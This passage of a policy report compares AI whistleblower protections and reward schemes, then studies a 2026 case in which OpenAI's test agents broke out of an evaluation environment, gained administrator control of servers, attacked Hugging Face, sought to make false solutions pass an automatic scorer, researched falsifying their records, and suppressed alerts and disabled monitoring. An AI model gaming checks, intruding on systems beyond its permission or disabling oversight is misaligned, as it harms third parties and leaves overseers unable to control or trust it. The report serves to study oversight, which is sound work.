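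SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger because it defines catastrophic risk the same way New York's RAISE Act does. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a cyberattack of any size if a person directed the model to carry it out.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One such incident is the theft of a model's weights that leads to a loss of property. LawAI therefore thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security, though a narrow reading would include only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered, but that a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025) reports in *California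 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

At a data centre, an engineer who secures the network has a good claim to be a covered employee, and a guard who controls access to the machine hall has a fair one. A technician who replaces broken chips has a weak claim. The accountant who pays the electricity bill has almost none, but may be the first to notice an undisclosed building. Before reporting anything, they would all have to guess how a court would interpret the definition of a covered employee, and they would find out only after losing their jobs.

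Employees outside the definition still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency, and SB 53 added three breaches they can report: a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, an undisclosed safety incident, and a failure to follow the company's published safety framework. LawAI notes that employees can now, for the first time, correct what a company says about its framework, though only to the authorities.

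Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with its directors every quarter, excluding any director the report accuses. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who wrote a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to claim retaliation, so someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use it properly and still have no remedy.

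A court can order temporary relief quickly, without waiting for an appeal, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the only serious threat to a large developer is a lawsuit by the employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions penalties of up to $1 million, but LawAI explains that these apply to SB 53's other duties.

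### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone, including a foreign power, steal AI technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law on developing or using AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger.

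That last clause is the bill's main advantage over SB 53. It requires the danger to be "substantial and specific", a standard used to protect federal government employees for decades, but sets no minimum number of deaths. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than California's law because it protects more people and a wider range of disclosures.

Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. After 180 days, the employee could take the case to a jury in federal court, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would also override contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration.

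Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act disagree about whom it protects. Legal 500 reads it as covering independent contractors, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, attribute that protection to a later version. They also warn that the Act could fail to protect evaluators whom developers hire to test their models, and employees who report breaches of state AI law. The second gap is serious because state law currently sets frontier developers' duties.

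The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Chuck Grassley, who introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

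### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act creates no employee protections, so staff depend on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is stronger than California's in two ways. It protects individual contractors as well as employees, and it covers any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which LawAI interprets to include significant harm to one person. However, people must normally try to tell their employer before going to the authorities.

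The EU's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for people who work for or with developers of AI models. They can report breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act. It also covers contractors, suppliers' staff and relatives who might face retaliation. If an employer dismisses someone who made a report, the employer must prove that the dismissal was unrelated to it.

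| | California (SB 53 and general law) | Federal bill (pending) | New York (general law) | EU (AI Office channel and directive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Covered employees; all employees for breaches of law | Current and former employees, and probably contractors | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Anyone with a work link, including suppliers' staff |
| What | Breaches of law; catastrophic risks | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, neglected dangers | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
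| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers; other agencies for breaches of law | Federal authorities or the company | Managers, then public bodies | AI Office, national authorities or the company |
| Burden of proof | Shifts to the employer | Probably shifts to the employer | Mainly on the employee | Shifts to the employer |
| Main remedies | Court orders, damages, legal fees | Labor Department ruling or jury trial | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages | Compensation and interim relief in national courts |
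| Reward | None | None | None | None |

### Who could report a hidden cluster?

Suppose a developer builds a hall of AI chips without telling any authority, and trains a model there. One of the developer's technicians, a contractor who installed the cooling and an engineer from the chip supplier all know about the hall.

In the United States, an undeclared data hall is probably legal, which is the first problem for staff who want to report one. No general federal rule has required companies to declare large clusters since President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, and California and New York do not require it either. Reporting that the hall exists therefore reveals no breach. The report would also have to show something like smuggled chips, generators without a permit, or a failure to run a test that the company promised in its safety framework.

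If the technician knew of such a breach, California's general law would protect the report, but only if California law governed the technician's employment. Many of the largest data centres are in other states. The contractor is in a worse position, because the state's Labor Code protects employees. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company for a long period could argue that they are employees in practice. Agency workers have a better argument, since the general law counts a "client employer" as an employer, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

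SB 53's own section applies only to frontier developers, so it would not stop a chip supplier from punishing its engineer. The general law might protect the engineer if the report concerned a crime such as smuggling. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.7* (2023) describes the Attorney General's hotline as open to any "persons" with information about a possible breach, so all three could call it, but being allowed to call would not itself protect them from dismissal.

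The federal bill and New York's law would let the technician, and probably the contractor, report a danger without identifying a breach. The supplier's engineer would be protected only if the law also bound the supplier. But a hall full of chips is not in itself a substantial and specific danger. The technician, who can count the machines, may not know what the model can do, and the researchers who do know may never have seen the building.

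The European scheme fits the case best, because the AI Act already requires developers that sell the largest models in the EU to record their training compute. Anyone who knew that the hall made this record false could report a breach, and all three would count as whistleblowers. An American technician could also use the European channel, but European law would do little to help them get back a job in Texas.

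A duty to declare large clusters would help these three people more than a broader definition of "employee" would. Every scheme in the table protects reports of a breach, and under such a duty, failing to declare the hidden hall would be a breach that a technician could recognise.

### How the SEC pays for tips

None of these laws pays whistleblowers. The best-known scheme that does belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets. Congress created the scheme in 2010, after the financial crisis. A whistleblower gives the SEC original information about a breach of securities law, and can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits it. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30% of the money it collects.

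*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that in the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and awarded about $255 million to 47 people. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips, so the total is less alarming than it looks. The year before, the SEC awarded about $600 million. Since no award can exceed 30% of the penalties, the penalties behind that sum must have been at least $2 billion.

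Whistleblower schemes need staff to read the tips. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 people sort the SEC's tips, which would mean between 500 and 830 tips each in 2024. An AI office would presumably get far fewer, but it would need staff who could tell whether a claim about a training run was plausible.

The SEC can already receive some tips about AI companies. A developer that lied to its investors about its computing power could be breaking securities law. If it lied only to a safety regulator, the SEC would usually have no case, and the informant would get no reward.

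The leading court case on the programme's limits, Digital Realty Trust v. Somers, involved a data centre company. Paul Somers, a vice president there, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the 2010 law's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The ruling leaves employees without that protection if they try to solve a problem internally first. SB 53 and the federal bill avoid this problem by also protecting internal reports.

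### Do rewards and protection work?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Health care provided a test of whether rewards encourage reporting, because the government pays for much of American health care and the False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries.

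That gap is large, but health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards for whistleblowers. The sample also excludes undiscovered frauds.

A later study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), comes closer to isolating the effect of money because it uses appeals court decisions that increased the financial incentives under the same Act. After those decisions, insiders filed more lawsuits. The government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

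Stronger protection can also encourage false reports. In a laboratory experiment described in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), participants played employers who might break the rules, employees who might report them, and prosecutors. Protection that was easy to obtain led to more truthful reports but also more false ones, and prosecutors came to trust reports less. Requiring hard evidence reduced the problem. All the AI laws above use the easier test of reasonable belief.

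False reports weaken deterrence only if they succeed. Let p be the chance that a cheating firm pays a penalty, a the chance that an honest firm pays one because of a false report, and F the loss. Cheating raises the firm's expected loss by only

(p − a) × F.

In the example at the start, inspections and whistleblowing together raised the expected loss from cheating to $220 million, just above the $200 million gain. If false reports also gave honest firms a 5% chance of the same penalty, cheating would add only (0.44 − 0.05) × $500 million = $195 million to a firm's expected loss, and would be profitable again.

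This is a smaller worry for reports about compute than for reports of most other kinds of misconduct. An official can visit a building to check a claim that it holds 20,000 undeclared chips, but a claim that managers ignored a safety concern is much harder to confirm.

Beri and Baker looked at whistleblowers' motives and fates. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and gave ranges where the record was incomplete:

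| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation that did wrong | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43–57% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on a report | 40–83% |

Most of the whistleblowers in the sample had moral motives, but only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample is weak evidence of how many more people would report for money. It includes only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, and leaves out everyone who stayed silent. This selection probably explains why just 13% sought anonymity. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting experimental evidence on whether money "crowds out" conscience. They conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh this risk, which seems right given the studies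 of the False Claims Act.

Reports about AI may also come too late. At least two-thirds of the 30 made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is reasonably quick for a three-year fraud, the median length of the ongoing cases with a known end. But a training run takes months, so a report at that speed might reach a regulator after the company had trained and deployed the model.

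No AI-specific reward scheme exists, but the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would create something close to one. It would pay people who report violations of the export controls on AI chips. At the start of December 2026, members of Congress were trying to add chip export rules to the defence bill. The reward bill is not among the four bills that Lau and colleagues name as sources of those provisions.

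### What a scheme for AI compute would need

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a whistleblower scheme designed for large-scale computing. The scheme is meant for treaties between rival states, but much of it would work for a domestic regulator.

If a company secretly misused a data centre it had declared to officials, the witnesses would include researchers, managers and the staff who run the cluster. If it hid the whole data centre, builders, maintenance workers, guards, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and legal staff might also know. Hiding a data centre therefore exposes a company to more potential informants than misusing a declared one.

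Many of these people would not realise that they had seen a violation, because they do not know what the company has told the regulator. Baker and colleagues propose letting them check. An employee would read the declarations relevant to his or her job on a computer in a supervised room. Representatives of the company and the regulator would be present, but neither could see the screen. An engineer who had wired 50,000 chips would notice if the company had declared only 20,000. The regulator would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it to confirm that the company had shown its staff the declaration it had filed.

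Employees also need a safe way to talk to the regulator. A company can monitor its staff's computers and perhaps the rooms they work in, so encrypted messages may not protect them. Under the scheme, the company would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the regulator controls. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long conversation would not reveal an informant. Sending everyone would be impractical at a company the size of Amazon's cloud business, which has about 100,000 staff, so the regulator would concentrate on relevant roles. It could use publications and social media to check that the company had not left anyone out.

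Employees would need encouragement to speak up, which could include training, protection and money. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for allegations that someone else could confirm, to discourage people from making them up.

### Why staff might stay silent

A company can respond by telling fewer people. If N people know about a violation and each has an independent chance c of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

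1 − (1 − c)^N.

Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting, the probability of at least one report is 95% with 300 people and 5% with five. A reward that tripled each person's chance to 3% would raise the probability for five people only to 14%. Projects may need fewer people as companies hand more engineering to AI agents.

Checking declarations is the best response to secrecy because it can use the knowledge of people who are not in on the plan, but it does not address loyalty. Colleagues share friends and beliefs about their work, and fear the same managers, so their chances of reporting are not really independent. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as tight-knit, which makes the social consequences of reporting worse. Baker and colleagues concede that a company with enough secrecy and loyalty might get every accomplice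 to lie.

Shares give staff a more measurable reason to say nothing. Let L be what an employee expects to lose by reporting, S the penalty on the company, r the share paid as a reward and s the chance that the report succeeds. Money alone makes reporting worthwhile if

s × r × S ≥ L.

Someone with as much at stake as Kokotajlo would lose $2 million. For a 30% reward to cover that loss on average, the penalty would have to be about $6.7 million if the report were certain to succeed, or about $27 million if it had a one-in-four chance. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so an SEC-style reward added to it would pay at most $300,000.

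Beri and Baker therefore want much larger penalties and, if those are not large enough, would pay whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does. They would keep the reward below the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit. Protection can also reduce L, for instance by stopping a company from cancelling a whistleblower's shares. Kokotajlo was willing to give up the money for no reward, so a scheme does not have to offer every employee more than their shares are worth.

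Trade secrets are a legal obstacle to whistleblowing as well as an excuse. California's general whistleblower law has an exception for trade secrets, and a company could easily claim that the size and location of its clusters are secret. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, which gives the employees it covers another advantage over their colleagues. A 2016 federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so to report a suspected breach of the law.

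Companies can fairly object that an employee who copied a model's weights to prove a violation could do more damage than the violation itself. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand that employees may describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but may not take models, data or code out of the company.

The hardest case is conduct that is dangerous but legal. Sayidali and her co-authors find it unclear whether current law would have protected any OpenAI employee who had warned the government before the company's agents broke into another firm's systems in July 2026. A standard based on danger, like the one in the federal bill, would remove that doubt, but it would not ensure that anyone acted on the warning. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state office that receives incident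 reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. A supervisor with the powers Wills proposes could act on such a warning.

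## The 2026 OpenAI agent incident and the dismissal of three researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to share. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. There is an unusually detailed record of how outsiders found out what had happened on an AI company's own machines, although nobody in this case was hiding a training run.

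### What happened in July

During a cybersecurity evaluation of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model drove most of the activity. Only a few employees used this model, and the company did not intend to release it. This was therefore internal use, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts and New York's RAISE Act will cover only through quarterly summaries.

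| Date in 2026 | Event | Who outside OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages on an internal server, and some reach the internet; an internal team notices late in the month | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the evaluation but advise that it need not stop | Apparently nobody |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of the server, and take it offline | The maker of the server's software, from 6 July |
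| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public, but without OpenAI's name |
| 19 July | Agents take control of some of OpenAI's own research computers and set off another alert | Apparently nobody |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
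| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident | The public |

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On 5 July staff dealt with the compromised server, but incident-response leaders did not yet realise that agents were using it to work together.

Outsiders heard about the incident because the agents had attacked a company that chose to disclose the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same event. Hugging Face had already come across the address of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack without help.

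A cloud provider would not have detected any of this from its billing records. OpenAI's research environment used some cloud services, but the chip hours would presumably have looked like those of an ordinary evaluation.

### METR's inquiry

By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first announcement and promised more after an internal review. In that update, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how the models had behaved. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research studies AI safety.

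The results appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to make a false solution pass.

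The investigators depended on OpenAI for every record. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators could not tell from them how many agents had taken no part. METR noted that the data was incomplete. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything.

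METR then checked how complete its records were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A regulator could test a company's chip logs similarly, by picking jobs at random and asking for the matching records.

The investigators still could not query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that these agents had misled it. It also could not rule out that agents had altered the message archive, because OpenAI copied the archive only after agents had gained administrator-level access to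 its systems.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own computers on 19 July. The agreed questions also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. Any investigator who depends on companies for future invitations will face the same pressure.

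The inquiry provides strong evidence of what the agents did in one week, but little evidence of how the company managed them. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months. A regulator would also have to pay for the analysis. Six days' work on this one incident took $400,000 of model use, about 4% of New York's budget for the RAISE Act.

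### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak describes himself as OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

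OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In their full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they referred to a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described publicly, but gave no details. They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

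A Wall Street Journal article, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. It says OpenAI's security staff asked them in September to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their messages to this person to disappear. Free Press Journal identifies the outside researcher as Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's inquiry. However, the suspected leak reportedly concerned the design of a newer model, not the July incident.

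By their own accounts, OpenAI gave the three researchers different reasons:

- Korbak says he heard that the problem was the way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.
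- Wang says the reason was her access to an executive's email, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. She had needed the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she later opened a confidential email by accident and told the executive.

In an open letter, the three researchers denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's new model designs. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

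The two sides' accounts could both be partly true. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR without covering everything he might tell an outside researcher. Even if a researcher did breach policy, OpenAI could have had other motives for the dismissal. OpenAI holds most of the evidence that might settle the matter, and some of the messages may no longer exist.

For oversight, the uncertainty about the rules may matter more than who is right. In their letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Until it does, employees cannot be sure when helping an investigator counts as leaking. Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

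### Which protections could apply?

Most whistleblower protection depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it would not cover conversations with METR, a private body, even though OpenAI had invited METR in.

SB 53's whistleblower protections might cover warnings made inside the company. Korbak says he had argued for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believes the company dismissed him for it. As a safety researcher, he has a good claim to be a covered employee. He would still need reasonable grounds for thinking that the problem met the law's high threshold for danger. If he could also link his warnings to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, which could hardly meet it without giving a court the details it has kept from the public.

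If anyone did pass model designs to an outside researcher, which the three deny, the law would give that person little protection. Model designs are trade secrets, and the federal protection for disclosing trade secrets to officials does not cover disclosure to a nonprofit evaluator.

In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements might penalise people for reporting concerns. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

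Legislators could close this gap by protecting employees who talk to an evaluator their company has invited, at least when they discuss subjects within the agreed scope. The company could still forbid staff from handing over model weights or unrelated designs.

### What the authorities did

State officials began to demand information in August. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those names would lead investigators to some of the best witnesses, but would also identify people who may have expected only their managers to know about their concerns. Colleagues might conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

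A coalition of state attorneys general also called for more transparency. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI describes the model as internal only.

California went furthest. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, as Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports. He already had a binding agreement with OpenAI, from its 2025 restructuring, that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

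Bonta sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) and that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

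Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two named defendants. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court treated each of 80 cases as one violation, the penalties would be

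80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

If it instead counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, the total would be $3.5 million. Both sums are trivial for OpenAI, so the order to change its testing is the serious threat.

Neither law was written with AI in mind. New York's RAISE Act was written for AI, but it was not in force, and its duty to report critical safety incidents might not have applied anyway. The attack caused no known death or injury. Some agents researched ways to falsify their own records, which could count as deceiving the developer, but METR found that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Even if the duty had applied, the 72-hour deadline would probably have fallen on 23 July, two days after OpenAI made the incident public.

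Bonta's subpoenas seem to have produced little so far. In the complaint he describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. METR, which had no legal powers and came at OpenAI's invitation and on its terms, received more than a thousand transcripts within three weeks of its first visit.

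The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began its own investigation in the summer. It sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. The FTC is relying on its power to sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, which it has used against companies that failed to protect customers' data.

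The California and FTC cases both depend partly on what the companies told the public. Consumer protection law would be less effective against a developer that had made no promises about its testing and whose agents had stayed inside its own network.

### What other tools might have revealed

No regulator had a permanent team at OpenAI or a right to inspect its premises. Any claim about what a permanent team, inspections or a better reporting channel for staff would have revealed is an inference from the dates that OpenAI and METR have published.

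A permanent team like the one Wills proposes could have learned on 27 June that agents were misusing an internal server, if it had received OpenAI's security alerts. That was two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The team would almost certainly have known by 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that agents controlled the server.

The supervisor might still have done nothing. The employees who handled the June alert saw no need to stop the evaluation, and officials who knew the system less well could easily have agreed with them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also identified serious problems and then hesitated. A fixed rule would probably have achieved more. For example, it could have required evaluations to stop whenever agents gained administrator-level control of a system, and to restart only with the supervisor's approval. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after discovering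 that agents had gained such control, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

Supervisors could not rely entirely on a live feed either. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Officials who received data from the same monitoring system would have missed whatever the company missed.

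In theory, a protected whistleblowing channel could have alerted officials earliest, because an internal team noticed the message board in late May. Several researchers told METR that the models had been creating such boards since at least that month. But few of them would have thought odd behaviour in a training run was a matter for the authorities, and it would hardly have met SB 53's standard of danger. The channel would have been more useful from late July, when staff could have told officials which events METR's inquiry left out. OpenAI disclosed those events in August, so a tip might have informed officials a few weeks sooner.

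A right of entry would have revealed very little before the attack. An inspector who counted the chips in June would have found the expected machines running an authorised evaluation. After 21 July, a right of entry would have been valuable if it covered offices and records as well as data halls. Officials could have copied the logs immediately and chosen which dates and questions to investigate, including the events of May and 19 July. They could not have come much earlier, because until 20 July even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible.

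All of these dates would be different if the agents had never left OpenAI's network. The takeover of OpenAI's own computers on 19 July harmed no other company, and outsiders might never have heard of it without the connection to Hugging Face. A secret training run would have no outside victim either. Unless an employee spoke up, officials would find it only if they already had access to the company's records or a reason to inspect the right building.

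## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Inspectors who work at a site every day can look around without waiting for a tip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees the country's civilian reactors, has posted inspectors at nuclear power plants for about 50 years. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, it began with a trial in 1974 and launched the full programme in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. The agency wanted to know more about conditions inside plants, check operators' work independently and respond better to incidents.

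Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC employs about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

### Access, routine and length of posting

Under the federal rule on inspections, which FindLaw reproduces, a plant's owner must give the inspectors a private, rent-free office on site. Inspectors who have met the security and radiation rules have the same immediate access to the plant as its regular employees. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived, so an inspector's routine walks around the plant are also unannounced inspections.

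Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the owner has fixed the problems it has recorded. They also ask employees about safety concerns and can receive formal allegations from them. The NRC publishes their assessments every quarter, whereas bank examiners' findings mostly stay confidential.

Inspectors usually live near the plant, which creates a risk of regulatory capture. The NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff, makes them disclose any earlier relationships, and limits how long they can stay at one plant. In September 2025 the Commission raised this limit from seven years to ten because it had trouble filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The old limit forced inspectors to move at least every seven years (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The NRC reports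 that seven resident offices were still less than 90% staffed in 2025. By raising the limit, the NRC has accepted more risk of capture to keep its staff. Ten years is twice the usual maximum for the head of a Federal Reserve team at a large bank.

### How the NRC grades its findings

Since 2000 the NRC has graded findings by colour. Green means very low safety significance, and white, yellow and red indicate progressively greater significance. The NRC uses the same colours for figures that owners report, such as the number of unplanned changes in power.

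An owner must fix the problem behind a green finding, but the NRC can choose to take no formal action. More serious findings can lead to extra inspections, or to an order that changes, suspends or revokes the plant's licence. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its first 28 years. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, after control room staff fell asleep on duty. In 2004 the maximum fine was $120,000 per violation per day.

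The nuclear industry pays for most of the NRC's work through fees, which covered about $546 million (87%) of its $626 million budget in the 2004 fiscal year.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

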